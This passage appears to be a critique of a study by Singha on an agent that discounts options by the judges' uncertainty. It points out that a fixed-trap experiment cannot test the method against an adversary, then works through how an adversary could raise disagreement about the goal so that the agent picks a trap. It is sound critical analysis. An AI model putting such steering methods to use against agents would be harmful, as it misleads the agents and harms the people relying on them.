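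Singha assumes that large errors occur only where uncertainty is high. This is plausible when errors come from a lack of data, but an adversary would search for places where the estimates agree and are wrong. Singha's traps stayed in fixed positions, so the experiment did not test the method against such an adversary.

The formula also suggests that an adversary could steer the agent by making it cautious. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and a trap is worth 4. If the agent is certain about both, it goes to the goal. But if an adversary can make the judges disagree about the goal, so that its weighted uncertainty rises to 3, the goal's score falls to 10/4, or 2.5. The trap's score is still 4, so the agent goes there instead.
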